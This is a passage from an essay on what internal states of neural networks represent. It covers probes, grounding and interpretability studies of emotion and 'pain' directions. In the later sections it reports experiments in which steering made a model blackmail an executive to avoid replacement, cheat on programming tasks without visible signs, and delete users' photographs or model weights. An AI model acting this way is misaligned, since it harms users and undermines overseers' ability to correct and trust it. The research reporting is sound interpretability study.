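*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, because this makes claims about what a model represents much less general. The second objection has some force, since we would like to say that BERT represents nouns, not just that it represents them for judging grammar. But the third criterion excludes cases that the others admit. A thermal fuse carries information about heat, and a circuit uses the fuse to shut itself off, yet few people would say that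 a blown fuse has made a claim about the temperature.

### Information that a system could use

Harding's second criterion is stricter than the standard that many scientists apply. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. They separate four features that an internal state may have: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, its format makes the information usable, and the system uses it.

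A state can have some of these features without the others. The retina's output carries information about which object a person is looking at, but in a format that needs a great deal of further processing. A sufficiently complicated probe could identify the object from that output, but this would tell us little about what the next stage of the brain can do with it, so researchers often prefer simple probes. The texture of a maze's walls, by contrast, may be easy to read from a rat's brain but useless to the rat for finding the cheese, though it could be useful for climbing out.

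Baker and colleagues sort existing uses of the word "representation" into three levels. The first includes any state that carries information, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The second requires the information to be useful or in a usable format, and the third requires the system to use it. They don't rank the levels, since each suits a different kind of research. Someone who wants to control a robotic arm with signals from a patient's brain needs usable signals, whether or not the brain was already using them.

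The levels also differ in how they treat error. A person who puts on prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of a cup, but her visual system carries as much information about the cup as before, so there is no mistake at the first level. At the second, scientists can count a state as mistaken relative to a task they assume it serves, as when a brain area for recognising people responds to an electric socket that looks like a face. At the third, they look for the state that caused the failure by having the effects it would have had if, say, a cup had been there. A system can also misuse a good signal, so a failure doesn't always mean that a state was wrong.

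### A robot with a hot joint

Suppose that researchers probe the controller of a robot that learned to lift boxes, and the probe identifies "joint overheating" with 95% accuracy. This sounds impressive until we learn that the joint was normal in 95% of the samples. A program that always answered "normal" would do just as well. The following invented results show how little the figure means:

| | Probe answers "overheating" | Probe answers "normal" | Total |
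|---|---|---|---|
| Joint overheating | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Joint normal | 400 | 9,100 | 9,500 |

The probe is right 9,500 times out of 10,000, as often as the lazy program. But the probe's alarm carries information, because the probability of overheating is 50% when it gives the alarm and only 5% overall. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the scores for hot joints and for normal ones, is 88% for the probe (the average of 80% and 95.8%) and 50% for the lazy program. In Harding's terms, the uncertainty about the joint is about 0.29 bits. If the probe gives probabilities that match the table, its average loss is about 0.16 bits, so the activity carries at least 0.13 bits about overheating.

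So this probe beats the baseline that matters. It might still be reading something else, such as the weight of the box, because joints overheat when the robot lifts heavy boxes. Let us suppose that the researchers compare boxes of equal weight and the probe still works. They then make three more discoveries:

1. When they remove the signal, the robot no longer rests its hot joint and goes on lifting until the motor burns out. Removing random patterns doesn't have this effect.
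2. When they warm the temperature sensor with a lamp, the signal stays off, because the controller also takes account of the motor's current. When they tamper with the current meter as well, the signal comes on and the robot rests a cool joint.
3. The signal doesn't always produce the same movement. The robot may rest the arm, use the other one, move into the shade or call a technician.

Philosophers would accept at different points that the signal has content:

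| Position | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Representing is carrying information | The probe beats the baseline |
| Dretske | The robot uses the signal, and training gave the signal this role because it indicated overheating |
| Millikan | The robot uses the signal, and training kept the response because it worked when the joint was too hot |
| Burge | The signal follows the joint's temperature and not just the sensor's |
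| Ward | The signal can protect the joint by different means (this would make it a command) |
| Ramsey | We can't explain what the robot does as well without mentioning heat |
| Hutto and Myin | Nothing on this list |

The second discovery matters for more than Burge's test. If the lamp alone had turned the signal on, we could have said that the signal meant "the sensor is warm" and was correct. That reading doesn't fit if the signal doesn't respond to the lamp. Harding's correction would also be informative, because if the robot finished its work on time when the researchers switched off the false signal, the signal would explain the delay.

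Ramsey could still call the signal a relay after the first discovery, since a thermal fuse would also save the motor. The third discovery makes this less plausible, because the robot's actions have little in common except that they let the joint cool. We could trace each movement through the circuits without mentioning heat, as a defender of Ramsey might object, but the same is true of Ramsey's own toy car with the groove.

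On Dretske's and Millikan's theories, whether a signal has content depends partly on its history, which no probe or intervention can reveal. Two controllers could be numerically identical and differ only in their history, as Shea's robot and its chance copy do. To apply either theory, the researchers would have to examine the training records and decide whether that training could give a signal a function at all.

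### Whether text can connect a network to the world

The researchers can check the robot's joint with a thermometer, but it is much less clear what to check for a language model that has only dealt with text. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two people on desert islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one person in the other's place. It may respond sensibly to a message about coconuts, but Bender and Koller think it has no way of representing coconuts, because nothing connects its signals to actual coconuts.

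In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) considers whether structure could provide the connection. In a *structural correspondence*, relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside, as Morgan found with a thermostat's strip and the temperature. The best-known biological example is a set of cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active when the rat is in one place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to several models of navigation, a rat can use this network to find the shortest way to its goal without moving.

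Language models contain similar patterns. In an early model, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". Abdou and colleagues (2021) found a modest but statistically significant match between the activity that colour words produce in three models and the similarities among the colours. Gurnee and Tegmark found activity in models such as Llama 2 that follows the order of historical events and the locations of landmarks.

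Williams warns against concluding from such matches that these models represent colours or dates, because the matches are common, as the earlier case of the subway map suggests. Like most defenders of the approach, Williams also requires that the system has a task, that the outcome depends on the component with the matching structure, and that success depends on how good the match is.

A match between a network's activity and the world could be a coincidence, or the activity might match the structure of text, which in turn matches the structure of the world. Suppose that a model's vectors for cities form a rough map of Europe. This might be only because people tend to mention nearby cities together. We could test this with pairs such as London and New York, which people often mention together although they are far apart. If we disturbed the vectors' match with the map but not their match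 with how often people mention cities together, and the model became worse at giving distances, its success would depend on the match with the map.

Even then, a sceptic could reply that the model's task is to produce likely text, and that it gives correct distances only because they are likely. This is the octopus objection again, now as a problem about tasks. Williams thinks a defender of world-involving content has to overcome it, but still treats the existence of such content as a live empirical possibility.

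Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that a vector can refer to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. For example, information about coconuts can reach a model through people who saw coconuts and wrote about them. The function can come from later training in which people reward good answers. They reward an answer about coconuts partly for being true, so success depends on facts about coconuts and not just on what someone would probably write. On this view, having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

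Williams thinks the indirect link faces a significant difficulty because people constantly write about things that are absent, past or imaginary. The appeal to human feedback has the same problem as the doctors' labels on the photographs of burns. People can reward only answers they *believe* to be true, so the function might be to match their beliefs. But teachers also correct children according to their own beliefs, and we don't conclude that the children's words refer only to those beliefs.

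Some researchers hope to avoid these questions by comparing models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) claims that large models become more alike inside because they all approximate the same reality. Landau and Keren reply that such similarity can't settle what any state is about, because it doesn't distinguish a correct state from an error or a mere correlation. They also cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible accidental correlations grows with model size. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more local ones survived.

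### Emotion vectors in Claude

Signals for emotions also raise the question of whose emotion the signal is about. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in neutral text.

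The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully reported taking Tylenol and asked for more. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the rest of the message was the same.

Steering with the vectors changed what the model did. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to rate each activity, as chess players are rated from their games. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In another test, the model played an AI assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model, used because the final version too often recognised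 that this was a test, blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the same amount reduced it to zero.

They then gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. As they went from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one transcript with the vector added, the model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate, so a reader could not have detected the signal from the text.

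To find out whose emotion the vectors concern, Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues in which the two speakers felt differently. They found one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever was speaking and a nearly unrelated set for the emotion of the other speaker. The results were almost the same whether the speaker was the human or the assistant, and when the dialogue was between "Person 1" and "Person 2". In its summary, Anthropic compares the model to an actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

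Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a lasting emotional state by training a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. The probe was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion, and the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. They didn't find a lasting state, though one might exist in some other form, and they don't claim that the model feels anything.

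### A direction for pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a signal that was specific to pain. They wrote 200 sentences, half of them about physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The others were about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless bodily sensations or nothing in particular. In each of 25 open models they calculated:

pain direction = average activity for pain − average activity for the controls

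They then removed the patterns that varied most among the control sentences. A randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher on this direction than a randomly chosen control 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Sentences about an injury described as painless score between the pain sentences and the other controls. The direction therefore responds somewhat to injury, but much more to felt pain.

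The pain direction's similarity to the directions for other bad states depends on how it is built. Two directions have a *cosine similarity* of 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The pain direction's similarity is 0.12 to fear and 0.21 to negative emotion, but these figures are low partly because the controls were subtracted. When Tagliabue and colleagues built all the directions by comparison with neutral sentences, the figures rose to 0.58 and 0.77.

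They also measured the direction in 420 short conversations, at the point where the model was about to reply. In standard deviations from each model's average, the results were:

| Conversation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Someone insults, rejects or manipulates the model | +0.43 |
| Neutral | −0.35 |
| The user is suffering | −0.60 |
| The user is in physical pain | −1.43 |

Steering with the direction made models write that they were worthless or failures, but they rarely mentioned bodies. Tagliabue and colleagues also trained three models not to deny having feelings, then offered them a choice of buttons. With the direction added, the models chose to delete a user's photographs, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with at most 5% without it. They chose the harmful buttons even when they got nothing in return, and Tagliabue and colleagues conclude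 that the direction mostly disrupts the models' usual avoidance of harm. It doesn't seem to make them try to escape from a bad state.

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested whether a model can report that the direction is active. Ferrara added it to three open models while they worked on ordinary tasks, then asked them what had changed. The options were pain, sadness, fear, an unemotional push or nothing. Since a model might guess from what it had just written, Ferrara compared its answers with those it gave when it saw only the altered text. Across all the conditions, the models almost never did better with the direction than with the text alone. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, never chose "pain" in 2,880 trials with the pain direction added.

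The information was still present, since a simple probe at the point where the report began could tell pain from sadness with a balanced accuracy of 98% to 100%. After a little extra training, the models reported the state on new tasks almost without error, even when the text was identical in every condition. The untrained models also used the signal when making choices. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and in 16% to 29% with a sadness direction. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the information was in a usable format, but the untrained models did not use it to report on themselves.

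Keeping the direction active during the question made little difference at about the dose Tagliabue and colleagues had used. At a higher dose, Llama-3.1-8B named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its descriptions of a neutral passage written by someone else. The steering therefore seems to have affected everything it wrote.

### Three hypotheses about the pain direction

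The direction might represent the concept of pain in text, it might represent a condition of the model, or it might only steer the output. These hypotheses make different predictions:

| Hypothesis | When the signal should be strong | What adding it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of pain in text | When the text concerns someone in pain | Make the model write as if someone were in pain |
| Condition of the model | When the model is in that condition, whatever the text is about | Make the model act as if it were in that condition |
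| Only steers output | At no particular time | Change the output |

The third hypothesis can't be right as it stands, because the signal responds to what the model reads. Steering experiments could still exaggerate the signal's normal effects, since a model may never produce so strong a signal by itself. Subtracting a vector gives better evidence of how the model ordinarily uses it. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the blackmail stopped when they subtracted the "desperate" vector, which comes closer to Harding's test than adding the vector could. It is also hard to find a command of Klein's kind in the pain direction, because a command to protect the body should make a system look after itself, and the steered models would delete their own weights.

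There is good evidence for some version of the first hypothesis. Ferrara built a second direction from sentences about other people's pain, and its cosine similarity to the first-person direction was between 0.63 and 0.73 in three models. A probe trained on one kind of sentence also worked well on the other. Two results count against an earlier public release's claim that the direction is only a signal for the topic of pain. Tagliabue and colleagues found the lowest scores of all when a user described a kidney stone, where a topic signal should be strong. First-person pain also moved the signal about twice as far as third-person pain.

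A better hypothesis is that the direction represents the pain of whichever character is speaking or about to speak. This would explain why the user's kidney stone has so little effect when the assistant is about to reply, and it fits what Sofroniew and colleagues found about emotions. Tagliabue and colleagues accept that their conversations can't separate the model's own pain from the current speaker's. But harm aimed at the model scored higher than the user's suffering in all 25 models, including 11 *base models*, which have learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant. For a base model, the user and the assistant are both just characters in a text, so this result makes it more likely that the direction represents the current speaker's pain.

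Ferrara's results don't fit this version perfectly. In one test, messages quoted the same 20 insults and threats but presented them as aimed at the assistant, a co-worker or the user. The signal was clearly strongest for the assistant in only 15 of 64 layers in the largest model, and in 6 of 28 and 3 of 32 in the others. In the late layers it was stronger for the other targets. It is hard to know how much weight this deserves, because the test used only 20 sentences and one way of presenting each target.

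The second hypothesis is difficult to test until someone specifies the condition. For the robot, it was the temperature of a joint, which we could measure without looking at the signal. Apart from rounding errors, the activity of a text-only language model depends entirely on its weights and the text so far, so the condition would have to be something that the text brings about in the model, such as high uncertainty about the next word or a conflict between two things it learned to do.

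Ferrara's finding that the models don't report the state isn't strong evidence against this hypothesis, because a state may have content even if, as with a frog, the animal can't report it. Also, if the direction normally represents some trouble in the model, adding it artificially creates a false alarm. A model that answers "nothing" may then be wrong only in missing the addition.

A fairer test would start with a condition that researchers could measure separately, such as the model's uncertainty. They would compare dull texts that make the model very uncertain with sad stories that it predicts easily. If the signal were strong for the dull texts and weak for the sad stories, it would be a good candidate for representing the model's own condition. The emotion study comes close to such a test in one transcript, where the "desperate" signal grew as the model's attempts to write a program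 kept failing. But the transcript also described the failures, so a signal for the concept of desperation would have grown too.
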